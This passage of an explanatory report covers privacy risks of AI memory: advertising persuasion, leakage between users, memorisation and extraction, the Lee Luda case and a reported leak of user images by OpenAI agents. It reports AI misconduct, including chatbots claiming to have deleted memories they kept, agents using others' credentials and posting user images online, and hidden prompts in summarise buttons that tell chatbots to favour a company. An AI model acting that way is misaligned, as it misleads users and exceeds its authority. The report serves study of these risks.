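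**The length of the relationship.** The study closest to a trial of real memory is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and no personal information for the rest.

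Most measures showed no effect of personalisation. People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed, whether or not it knew anything about them. At the end of the study, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Neither personalised group accepted more of the impossible suggestions. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and may be due to chance.

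After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation. Memory cannot explain this, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Its instructions to personalise replies may have made it sound presumptuous. Willingness to follow advice then rose in all three groups.

The memory group's rate of disclosing personal information also grew faster from day to day, which fits the simulations by Kaneko and colleagues in which remembered facts drew out new ones. But the chatbot was not trying to change anyone's mind, and the trial lasted only five days. The researchers all work for a company that offers memory in its own chatbot.

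A long relationship with a user could make a model more persuasive even if it stored nothing about them. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant was helpful or unhelpful at first and then argued for a wrong answer. Participants who had received feedback on their earlier answers agreed with the helpful assistant 67% of the time and with the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference. A user may therefore trust a chatbot's opinion of a job offer because its advice on spreadsheets has always worked, even if it knows nothing about their career.

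A system could also keep a record of what persuades a particular user. *MERIT* (2026) describes an agent that talks to the same user over several years and records which strategies worked, how receptive the user is and what they have conceded. Trials with demographic data provide almost no evidence about how effective such a record would be.

Repetition may also matter. When Hackenburg, Wagner and their colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign that reaches someone once would lose most of its effect, but a chatbot that someone uses every day could repeat its arguments. The researchers say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

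In the GPT-4 debates, the personalised model's advantage over humans was no longer significant on topics where people held strong opinions. People who already hold a firm view may be harder to influence, but many purchases involve no firm view.

### What advertisers could do with a chatbot

Advertisers have the clearest reason to want access to chats and memories. OpenAI's advertising pilot passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks of launch, according to CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026).

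*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments on how far a chatbot could steer shoppers. In them, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

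| How the service promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

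Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The large effect appeared when the model had instructions to promote the books, and labels did not reduce it significantly. A rule that kept advertisers' aims out of the chatbot's replies would therefore protect shoppers much better than one that only required labels.

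The experiment did not vary how much the models knew about shoppers, but the models personalised their pitches far more often for sponsored books than for others. The more they did this, the more likely the shopper was to choose a sponsored book, though this is only a correlation, and belittling the other books was more strongly associated with that choice. The stakes were also low, since participants were choosing a free book. The researchers expect that an advertiser who matched products to people's tastes could have a larger effect than they did with random products.

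Companies have some reason to make personalised adverts hard to notice. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites research by Tang and colleagues in which people often did not notice personalised adverts inside a chatbot's replies, but trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed them.

Personal data can be valuable to an advertiser even if it makes no message more persuasive, because it shows whom to approach. To take invented numbers, suppose a lender can pay to show 1,000 people an advert for expensive loans, and the advert persuades one in ten people who are in financial trouble and nobody else. If 2% of users are in trouble, showing the advert to random users reaches 20 of them and wins two customers. If the chatbot's memories identify 1,000 people in trouble, the same advert wins 100. The persuasion trials leave out this advantage because they measure only how well a model persuades the people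 it is given, while memory could also help a company choose whom to approach and when.

Some businesses have tried to influence chatbots without paying for adverts. According to CJR, Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in buttons that offered to summarise a web page with AI. The prompts instructed the user's chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. A user who pressed the button could get biased advice in later chats without knowing why.

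### Political campaigns and thieves

For political campaigns, the evidence suggests that a good model matters more than a detailed file on each voter. Hackenburg, Wagner and their colleagues cite reports that campaigns already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. They also point out that the companies that build the models could themselves gain influence by deciding which positions a model will argue for. A chatbot company also has an advantage over a campaign because it already has people's attention and stored memories of them, while a campaign must first get a voter to reply.

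A stolen profile can be dangerous even if personalised arguments are no more convincing than generic ones. Bogen warns in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that hostile states could use sensitive details for blackmail or counterintelligence. If a thief threatens to tell Ana's employer about her interview, the threat works because the information is true and private.

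### Whether memory repeats social media's business model

Bogen, who worked on AI policy at Meta and now runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, thinks chatbot companies have the same incentives as social networks. Language models are fairly interchangeable, so users can easily switch to a better one. Leaving becomes harder if a chatbot has years of memories about them, which benefits even a company without adverts. Chatbot companies also need money for computing power, and Bogen expects this to push them towards using what they store to sell sponsored products, promote political views or keep people online for longer.

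The essay's introduction describes how Facebook identified moments when users felt worthless and sold that information to advertisers, who could, for example, show beauty products to a girl who had just deleted a selfie. A chatbot would not have to infer her mood if she had already described it.

The companies present memory as a service to the user. OpenAI says that ChatGPT becomes more useful the more people use it, and CJR counted five statements in its memory documentation that users are in control. There is good support for the claim about usefulness, since memory does make replies more helpful and more consistent, but the claim about control has weaker support. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT had written nearly all of the memories they studied without a detected request from the user. In tests by Bogen's team, chatbots sometimes claimed to have deleted a memory when they had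 only stopped mentioning it, although a reader who tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT could not.

Better controls would address only part of Bogen's concern. Deleting every memory limits what a company can use to choose adverts or tailor a pitch. But the chatbots in the bookshop experiment steered most shoppers without stored memories, and no setting lets a user remove a sponsor's instructions from the model's context.

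## Leakage between users through shared memory and context

**Cross-user leakage** happens when one user's information reaches another user who should not have it. It can happen whenever several people share an assistant, even if nobody buys or steals the information.

### Degrees of leakage

Suppose Ana's team shares an assistant, and she privately asks it to help her prepare for an interview with a competitor. It could later leak this in several ways:

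- **Her words.** The assistant tells her manager that Ana has an interview on Thursday.
- **A conclusion drawn from them.** It advises her manager not to rely on Ana for a project next spring.
- **The fact that someone used it for something.** When a colleague asks what the team uses the assistant for, it mentions interview practice. It names nobody, but a team of five could probably guess.

A filter that searches replies for what Ana wrote might catch the remark about Thursday but would miss the advice about next spring. Models disclose such conclusions. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested six memory systems on ordinary tasks and found that replies disclosed sensitive connections in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the system. These rates do not measure how often a conclusion would reach another user of the same assistant.

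As the UMPeek tests suggested, a reply can also reveal a memory it never mentions. In one example from *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), a program did better than chance at telling from such a reply whether a particular memory was in the model's context. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that learning that a record exists can be harmful even when an outsider cannot reconstruct its contents.

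### Deciding who should have the information

Most information sharing between colleagues is harmless. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of **contextual integrity** (2004) gives a way to tell a leak from ordinary sharing. It holds that people keep their privacy when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which they gave it. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) lists the five elements that describe a flow. For example, Ana might tell the personnel department that she has to leave early on Tuesdays because of her son's asthma.

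| Element | In this example |
|---|---|
| Sender | Ana |
| Recipient | The personnel department |
| Subject | Her son |
| Type of information | Health |
| Norm of transmission | The department may use it to arrange her hours and must keep it confidential |

Changing one element can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. If the assistant tells a colleague about the asthma, the information reaches the wrong person, which is cross-user leakage. If it reminds the personnel department of the asthma during redundancy decisions, the department already had the information, but using it for this purpose breaks the norm. A system that only checks who may read a note would prevent the first violation but not the second.

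Asking each user for consent does not protect everyone whose information the assistant holds. Ana's son, for example, never used the assistant and did not agree to anything.

### From one person's chat to another's reply

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes an imaginary research group that shares an agent. One member runs crystallography experiments, and the agent saves the methods and settings that work best in a shared "playbook". When another member later asks what the group has been doing, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the first member's unpublished work. Nobody attacked the system or told it a secret, but the useful settings it saved also showed what the first member was working on.

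A leak like this takes four steps.

The assistant writes down what seems useful, which may be more than the task requires. In tests of agents that browse the web for a user, *AgentTell* (2026) found that the agents recorded a secret in 25.5% of sessions in which the task did not call for it. Once recorded, the secret leaked 84.8% of the time.

**The note loses its origin.** "The best temperature is 4°C" is just as useful without a record of who found it or whom they were willing to tell, and many systems have no good place to keep such details. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues) observes that designers build memory systems around a single user, although companies use them in groups and channels. *GateMem* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists hospitals, workplaces, campuses and households among the places where several people in different roles write to and read from the same memory.

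**The software retrieves notes by similarity.** Suppose Ana's manager asks who could lead a project next spring. The note about Ana's interview might score 0.74 for similarity to the question, one about a colleague's last project 0.69 and one about the printer 0.12 (these numbers are invented). If the software adds the top two notes to the context, it includes the one about the interview. The scores don't depend on who may read the notes.

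**The assistant repeats the note to someone else.** *FORGETMENOT* (2026) shows how easily this can happen when an agent writes to other people. When Google's Gemini sent emails for a user, it disclosed 71% of the personal details in its memory to a recipient at least once, although the user had not mentioned them in those conversations. The details included the user's immigration status and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. The recipients were outsiders rather than other users of the agent, and the demonstration was small and covered only one product.

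Retrieval is the easiest of these steps to test. According to Lin, Hao and colleagues, the *MemLeak* study by Mudgal and colleagues (2026) used synthetic users and traced leaks between them to searches of a pooled store, which returned other users' entries. Even a store with access rules can leak notes if the software doesn't apply the rules to every way of retrieving them. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test with 164 requests for notes that the rules should have withheld. Searching by meaning returned the forbidden note in 43.9% of cases, and requesting it by its identifier returned it every time.

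### What happened in 265 simulated workplaces

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed test of leakage within a team. In each of its 265 invented scenarios, a team member has to complete a task using facts that colleagues hold. The tasks include scheduling events, assigning software repairs and deciding whether a hospital patient can go home.

The researchers gave every fact two labels based on contextual integrity, one for whether the task's rules call for the fact and one for who may know it. To schedule a meeting, for example, the system needs to know that someone is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that she is seeing a doctor. Every task can be solved correctly without using private information.

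All eight models tested were instructed to put privacy first. In one arrangement, a single agent held everyone's information. In another, each person had their own agent, which had to ask the other agents for what it needed. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Improper facts used, single agent | Improper facts used, separate agents | Restricted facts that reached the wrong person, separate agents | Tasks correct, single agent | Tasks correct, separate agents |
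|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 9.2% | 13.4% | 73.7% | 59.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 11.9% | 13.1% | 76.3% | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1% | 10.4% | 11.9% | 70.4% | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 11.4% | 10.2% | 83.3% | 71.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 47.5% | 33.6% | 61.5% | 39.3% |

Across all eight models, separate agents reduced the average use of improper facts from 36.8% to 19.0%. They did this largely by sharing less of everything, so they also completed fewer tasks correctly. The researchers defined the rate at which facts reached the wrong person through the single agent as 100%, so the table has no column for it.

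These rates overstate how often a single conversation would leak. The researchers ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it leaked in any run. They also looked for improper facts in the material an agent gathered before it decided, and some of those facts might never have appeared in the final answer. The scenarios are synthetic, and each covers only one task, so they don't measure what builds up over months of use.

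Adding memory reduced leaks through messages but increased leaks overall. The researchers gave each GPT-5.6 Sol agent a private store and access to a common one. The share of needed facts that the agents found rose by 14 to 25 percentage points. They also asked each other fewer questions, so fewer restricted facts leaked through messages. Someone monitoring only the messages would have thought that memory improved privacy. But the total share of restricted facts that reached the wrong person, in messages or in memory, rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy.

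### Why the models' judgement is the bottleneck

Gupta and colleagues conclude that better system design helps, but that the models' own decisions limit how much. They base this on a comparison of different types of facts that the models should not have used. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked as the single agent, it used only 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task. But it used 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact it needed, such as the medical reason for an absence, and 42.9% of the facts that seemed relevant to the decision but that the rules did not allow.

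The model can evidently recognise private information and leave it out when it is irrelevant. It has much more trouble when a private fact looks useful, which is when a helpful assistant is most likely to mention it. Ana's interview, for example, is relevant to who should lead next spring's project.

Separating the agents does not remove this difficulty, because each agent still has to decide what to tell the others and what to write in the shared memory. The models did much better when the researchers marked the private details and supplied a version of each fact without them. But whoever prepares those versions has already decided what can be shared, which the model was supposed to do.

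People also sometimes disagree about the right decision. Gupta and colleagues asked specialists to check the labels for the information technology scenarios, and the specialists agreed with 86.5% of the labels about what a task called for and 80.6% of those about who may know a fact. Some of the models' errors are therefore debatable, but the models made far too many for such disagreement to explain them all.

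In these tests, every agent could read and write everything in the shared store. A store that checked who was asking could have blocked many of the leaks to the wrong person without relying on the model, but it could not have stopped an agent from misusing a fact its user was allowed to know.

### When an agent uses another person's password

A leaked fact does not always lead to harm. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied agents that keep passwords in shared memory and separated three events. Another person's login reaches the agent's context, the agent uses it, and something changes in that person's account. In their setup, an account could change only if the agent had used the login, so

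chance of harm = P(login in context) × P(agent uses it, if it is there) × P(account changes, if the agent uses it)

The researchers worked in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and put 763 past logins in one store. In their main configuration, the five notes retrieved for a task included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps the task required. The agents rarely used these logins. A DeepSeek model used them in 0 of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 used them in 0 of 30 runs.

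The researchers then tried to make misuse as likely as possible by replacing the user's own login for one app with another person's, worded as if it belonged to the user. Each of the seven models used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15. Claude Sonnet 5 used the login in 31 runs and changed the account in 15 of those, so the calculation is 1 × 31/35 × 15/31, or 43%. Because the test was designed to encourage misuse, this figure does not estimate how often such mistakes happen in practice. When the user's own login was also in the context, Sonnet and DeepSeek almost never misused the other person's.

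Ordinary tests of an agent's performance can miss this kind of error. In one run, the DeepSeek model bought the earbuds its user had asked for but paid with another person's saved card, and it still passed all nine of the task's checks.

### Separate stores and what they give up

Keeping a separate store for each user is the most dependable way to prevent leaks through memory. In the password study, it was the only change that stopped other people's logins from reaching the context, and it also blocked the leaks in *MemLeak*. But with separate stores, users can't benefit from each other's experience, and that benefit is often why a company wants a shared assistant.

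*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested a compromise called ShareMem. It shares experience between users, such as how to complete a booking, and a reminder of which personal preferences to look up, but keeps the preferences in each user's own store. Compared with fully separate stores, ShareMem raised the share of correct steps in web navigation by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points across four models. The average success rate on shopping, delivery and travel tasks rose by 1.3 to 2.5 points, and scores on a coding test rose by 0.2 to 2.9 out of 100.

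Sharing preferences as well gave lower average scores than ShareMem with every model on both the service tasks and the coding test. With Google's Gemma 4, the coding score fell from 57.6 to 50.1, probably because other people's conventions interfered with the user's own. A company therefore has little reason to pool its users' preferences, even if it cares only about performance.

These scores measure task success, not leakage. ShareMem relies on a model to remove personal details from each experience before sharing it, but this may not be enough. In the playbook example, the crystallographer's settings are experience rather than a preference, and sharing them would still reveal the project.

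In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) measured both benefits and leaks. They gave synthetic users private facts and planted these in files where an agent might come across them, such as a half-completed loan application. Their system, MIXUA, splits each session's record into reusable and protected material and sends each part to a separate writer. The writer that receives protected material can write only to that user's own memory. The other writer can share lessons with all users of one agent or with everyone.

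At most 0.02% of the researchers' probes found a planted fact in a memory it should not have reached. MIXUA also raised the share of tasks that agents completed by up to 16 percentage points over no memory, compared with 9 points when each user had a separate store.

The leak rate is encouraging but could understate the risk, because in most attempts the agents never saw the private facts. With MIXUA, they opened a planted file in only 11% to 26% of attempts. Users' preferences about documents leaked more often, appearing in another user's memory in 0.9% to 4.8% of probes. A search for planted facts would also miss a shared lesson that reveals what someone is working on.

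### Labels, access checks and the model's discretion

Keeping a common store but recording whose information each note contains takes fewer resources. So and colleagues compared otherwise identical notes about logins with and without the owner's name. Naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. However, when the memory was accurate to begin with, naming the owner led each model to complete three to five fewer tasks.

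The position of the name matters. Adding it as a tag at the end of the line helped some models but hardly affected Claude Sonnet 5, which used the wrong login in 28 of 35 runs, down from 31. When the system recorded the wrong owner, much of the misuse returned, so the name should come from the signed-in account, not from the model's guess about who is speaking. Even a correct label only influences what a model does with a note it has already read.

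An access check keeps the note out of the context altogether. In Liu's version, the software stores each note with its audience, the people who were in the conversation when the assistant recorded it. It adds the note to a later context only if

current viewers ⊆ audience of the note

which means that everyone who can see the new conversation was also in the old one. If the software can't tell who is present, it uses only public notes. A note from Ana's private chat can therefore never appear in a team channel, however relevant it is and whatever the model would have done with it.

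In Liu's 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the context. This follows from the rule, so the result mainly confirms that the software applied it correctly. The rule also distinguishes what Ana tells her manager alone from what she tells the whole team, because the audiences differ. Labels that name only one user would be the same for both.

The rule also blocks many harmless notes. Suppose Ana tells her manager about the interview in one chat and a friend on the team in another. If all three then talk to the assistant together, it can use neither note, although everyone already knows. When a new colleague joins a channel, the assistant can't use the channel's earlier conversations while the newcomer is present, unless those conversations were public. For many companies, that would defeat the purpose of shared memory. Liu accepts this excessive blocking because relaxing the rule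 would require software to guess who already knows what. When a summary combines several conversations, Liu's system can't check each fact separately, so it withholds some of these summaries from everyone except the agent's owner.

Bhattarai and Vu argue that important boundaries should always work like this, with mandatory labels that software outside the model enforces. A fixed rule can prevent a leak, whereas a model can only make one less likely. This is convincing for questions about who may read a note, but a person or a model still has to choose the label. If the agent in their research group had marked the playbook as suitable for all members, the software would have let all of them read it.

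Leaving the decision to the model is the most flexible approach, since the decision can then depend on why someone is asking. *PiSAs* shows that current models decide badly even with strict instructions. Adding a separate program to check what GPT-5.6 Sol had gathered reduced its use of improper facts from 24.8% to about 6%, but also reduced the share of necessary facts it kept from 97% to 78%.

A shared assistant needs both an access check and the model's judgement, because they address different parts of contextual integrity. The access check can control who receives information. Preventing the personnel department's assistant from bringing up a child's asthma in a redundancy decision requires an understanding of the request's purpose, and for now a person should probably review such decisions.

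### Leaks that involve no learning

In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. Even a title can reveal a good deal, such as "Preparing for a job interview". OpenAI took the service offline and traced the fault to an open-source library that handled saved user data. The titles leaked because the software fetched the wrong person's records, which could also happen in an email service, and not because the model had learned something from one user and repeated it to another. Turning off memory or opting out of training would therefore not have protected anyone whose chats had titles.

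Shared caches are a less obvious source of leaks. A model has to process a whole prompt before it can start its reply. To save work, a service may keep the intermediate results and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, which lets the reply start sooner. In a made-up example, the first user waits 2 seconds and the next waits 0.3. If customers share the cache, a quick start is a hint that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, call such indirect clues side channels and warn that applications built on language models are vulnerable to them, as other computer systems are.

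Timing reveals only that someone used the system for something, and an observer has to guess the text before testing for it. The content of the replies does not change, so this isn't learning either. *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure*, an engineer's blog post (Pan, 2026), lists prompt caches and memory stores among the layers where the separation between customers can fail unnoticed.

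A cache that returns a saved answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one is closer to shared memory. According to *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), another post on the same blog, one customer may then receive an answer containing another customer's data. Unlike shared memory, this cache bypasses the model, so the model cannot prevent the leak. The post recommends including the customer's identity in every cache lookup. This stops leaks between customers, but they then have to wait for new answers to questions the service has already answered for someone else.

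## Leakage between users through training

An access check can keep a note out of a model's context, but it doesn't affect what the model learned in training. If a company trains a model on its users' conversations and uses the same weights for everyone, one person's words could in principle appear in a reply to any user. This can happen only if the model memorized those words during training, and models memorize only a small part of their training text.

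### Why a model stores some text and not the rest

**Memorisation** is when a model stores specific training text in its weights and can later reproduce it. Suppose a company trains a model on a chat in which Ana wrote "Call me on 555 0142 after the interview". Many people write "call me on", so the model already predicts those words well, and training on them hardly changes the weights. Its error on the digits is large, and because nothing else in the data helps to predict them, training can reduce that error only by storing the number.

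One chat is rarely enough for a model to memorize a user's details, because the weights move only slightly and later training on other text may undo the change. But if Ana pastes 200 emails into her chats, each with her phone number in the signature, every copy moves the weights in the same direction. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models produced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Removing duplicates is therefore an easy way to reduce the risk, although a filter that looks for identical documents would miss a signature repeated in 200 different emails.

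Larger models memorise more. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues found that a model ten times as large could reproduce an extra 19% of their test passages. They deliberately included many repeated passages, so the figure doesn't apply to training data as a whole. Even a large model has limited capacity. Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes, far less than the tens of terabytes of text that can be used to train it.

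A model can make a correct statement about Ana without having memorised anything about her. If a colleague mentions that Ana has updated her online profile and now takes Thursday mornings off, the model may suggest that she is looking for a job. It can infer this from how people generally behave, even if Ana has never used a chatbot. Such guesses can be accurate. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-4 could infer personal attributes such as location and income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy.

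If the same model trained without Ana's chats would still give the answer, the model inferred it. Otherwise, the answer came from her data.

### How researchers measure memorisation

Retraining a large model to check one person's data costs too much, so researchers usually try to make the model reproduce text they know it trained on. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which is a property of the weights, from extraction, in which the model produces the text. A model may have memorised passages that nobody has extracted.

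The standard test, as *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes it, takes 100 tokens (text fragments) of training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it writes the other 50 exactly. The chance that it does so is the product of its probabilities for each token:

chance of extraction = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99, it has a 61% chance of reproducing a 50-token passage exactly. If it gives each one 0.5, which would be a good guess for ordinary prose, the chance is about one in a quadrillion, so a match of this length is very unlikely to be a coincidence. At the same probability, a five-token match has a 3% chance, and a researcher who tries often enough will find many.

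Researchers disagree about how much of a book a model can reproduce after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of text). *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Its measure counted any five words in a row that matched the book. The prompts were summaries that often contained phrases from the book, and each was run 100 times. Cooper calculates that a book with 300 excerpts would yield 30,000 replies, or about 100 times as much text as the book. The paper removed some of the overlap with the prompts but had no control experiment to show how many matches would occur by chance. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of hundreds of words, are real, but considers the 85–90% figure invalid.

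A test that requires 50 tokens, or about 37 words, works well for books but badly for secrets. Ana's phone number and the name of the firm that is interviewing her are much shorter, so a model could leak both and still pass. Researchers can study short secrets by planting their own. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini et al., 2019) inserted random numbers into training data and checked whether the model later assigned them a higher probability than other random numbers. Because nobody else had written those numbers, a much higher probability could only come from memorisation.

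### From GPT-2 to whole books

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could extract personal details from OpenAI's GPT-2. They had the model generate 600,000 pieces of text, picked out 1,800 that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 were. Some of these contained people's names or contact details, including one person's full name, address, email and phone number. A few of the memorised passages each came from a single document, though sometimes the document repeated them many times.

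Companies then trained chatbots to converse rather than continue text, which seemed to reduce leakage. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, and after a while it began to write out training data instead. For about $200, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, and nearly 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information. OpenAI's chat training had made the model less likely to produce this text but had not removed it from the weights. Cooper notes that fine-tuning can also make a model produce such text again.

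More recent models can reproduce far longer texts. Cooper and colleagues extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B. *Extracting books from production language models* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the same book almost word for word after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% without a bypass, while GPT-4.1 produced 4% before refusing to continue. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

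These results are weak evidence of how often a chatbot would repeat a user's chat, because copies and quotations of Harry Potter appear all over the web, while most conversations appear in the training data once. Du and colleagues surveyed attacks meant to detect whether a particular document was in a model's original training data, and found that under rigorous conditions most did no better than guessing. They attribute this to the enormous variety of the data and to models typically training on each item only once.

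Fine-tuning is riskier because the datasets are much smaller and the model often goes through them several times. The same survey reports that the attacks work much better on fine-tuned models. They also work on people's comparisons of replies, so an attacker can tell that a company trained on a user's ratings. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that models readily reproduce data from the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. The models often changed trivial details, so a search only for similar strings of letters would have missed at least nine-tenths of the reproduced data. A model that a company fine-tunes on the conversations of 50 employees is therefore much more likely to repeat what one person said than a chatbot trained on the conversations of millions.

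Training only on the model's replies, and not on what users wrote, offers some protection, but it may be incomplete. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines models fine-tuned for tasks such as planning medical follow-up, in which patients' details appear in the text the model reads but not in the answers it learns to give. The model may store those details anyway.

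Outsiders can't measure how often commercial chatbots repeat their users' chats, because confirming a leak requires the original conversation, which only the user and the company have. The researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT in 2023 could confirm only passages that also existed on the public web.

### Lee Luda

The clearest precedent for a chatbot leaking private conversations is Lee Luda (or Iruda), which the South Korean start-up ScatterLab released in December 2020 with the personality of a 20-year-old student. More than 750,000 people talked to it within three weeks. Some of them noticed that it mentioned what appeared to be real people's names, addresses and bank account numbers. It also made hateful remarks about minorities, and ScatterLab suspended it in January 2021.

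ScatterLab had built Luda from private messages on KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging app. The company got the messages through two of its other apps, including Science of Love, whose users uploaded conversations with a partner to learn how the partner felt about them. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that ScatterLab had used 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 users without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. The apps' privacy policy mentioned developing new services, but the Commission decided that users could not have expected this to mean Luda. The company had also collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent, and had posted 1,431 of the messages on the programming site GitHub. In April 2021 the Commission fined ScatterLab 103.3 million won, then about $93,000.

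Luda's leaks probably came mostly from its database of replies rather than from memorisation in the weights. ScatterLab trained a model on the messages, but according to the Commission, Luda chose its replies from about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written. When it mentioned a name, it could be repeating a sentence from somebody's chat. In this report's terms, the database worked more like shared memory, though nobody had agreed to share their messages. ScatterLab said its automatic filter had missed some names, which is hard to avoid with 100 million sentences.

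### OpenAI's agents and 53 images

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a more recent leak from training data, in which agents in its internal training and testing systems had posted images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. It had found 53 cases so far. The links weren't publicly listed, so a stranger would have needed the address to see an image. OpenAI said, "This is not an appropriate use of this data" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*).

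AI agents had access to the leaked images of ChatGPT users because OpenAI trains on anonymised user data, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, which carried a Reuters report. An agent that can open a file and reach the internet can post the file, so the leak did not require a model to memorise anything. Methods that prevent memorisation would not have prevented the leak, but keeping the agents away from either the images or the internet would have.

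In *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, Mills (2026) reports that the images came from people who had not opted out of training. OpenAI removes account details before training and then uses a program called Privacy Filter to remove names, contact details and account numbers. But three people familiar with its practices told Reuters that some personal details might remain. A photograph can also identify someone by their face or their front door. OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people.

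OpenAI could not warn the affected users. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that "our technical approach and privacy policy" prevented it from linking the images back to the people who provided them. Anonymisation makes it harder for a stranger to identify a user, but it can also prevent the company from telling that user about a leak. A company could keep a separate, restricted record of which file came from whom, but anyone who obtained the record could undo the anonymisation.

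The hosting companies have removed most of the images. OpenAI says the leaks happened before it added new safeguards in response to its agents' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Its review continues, and the number of images could rise because there are about 50 petabytes of data to search, according to Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' behaviour. The lawsuit centres on the break-ins at other organisations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has yet ruled on it.

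### A limit on what one user can change

Filters remove only the details they detect. Differential privacy instead limits how much anyone's data can affect the trained model, whatever the data contain. **User-level differential privacy** applies this limit to all of one user's data together.

Let D be the training data and D′ the same data without anything from Ana. Training involves chance, so each dataset could lead to many different models. A training method M has user-level differential privacy if, for every user and every set S of possible models,

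P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) allows for a small failure of the limit, and developers choose a tiny value for it. The definition makes the earlier thought experiment precise, because it compares the model with the one the company might have trained without Ana.

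To see what ε means, take δ = 0 and suppose that someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the company trained on Ana's data. The odds are 1 to 99. However they test the model, they can multiply those odds by at most e<sup>ε</sup>:

odds afterwards ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × odds before

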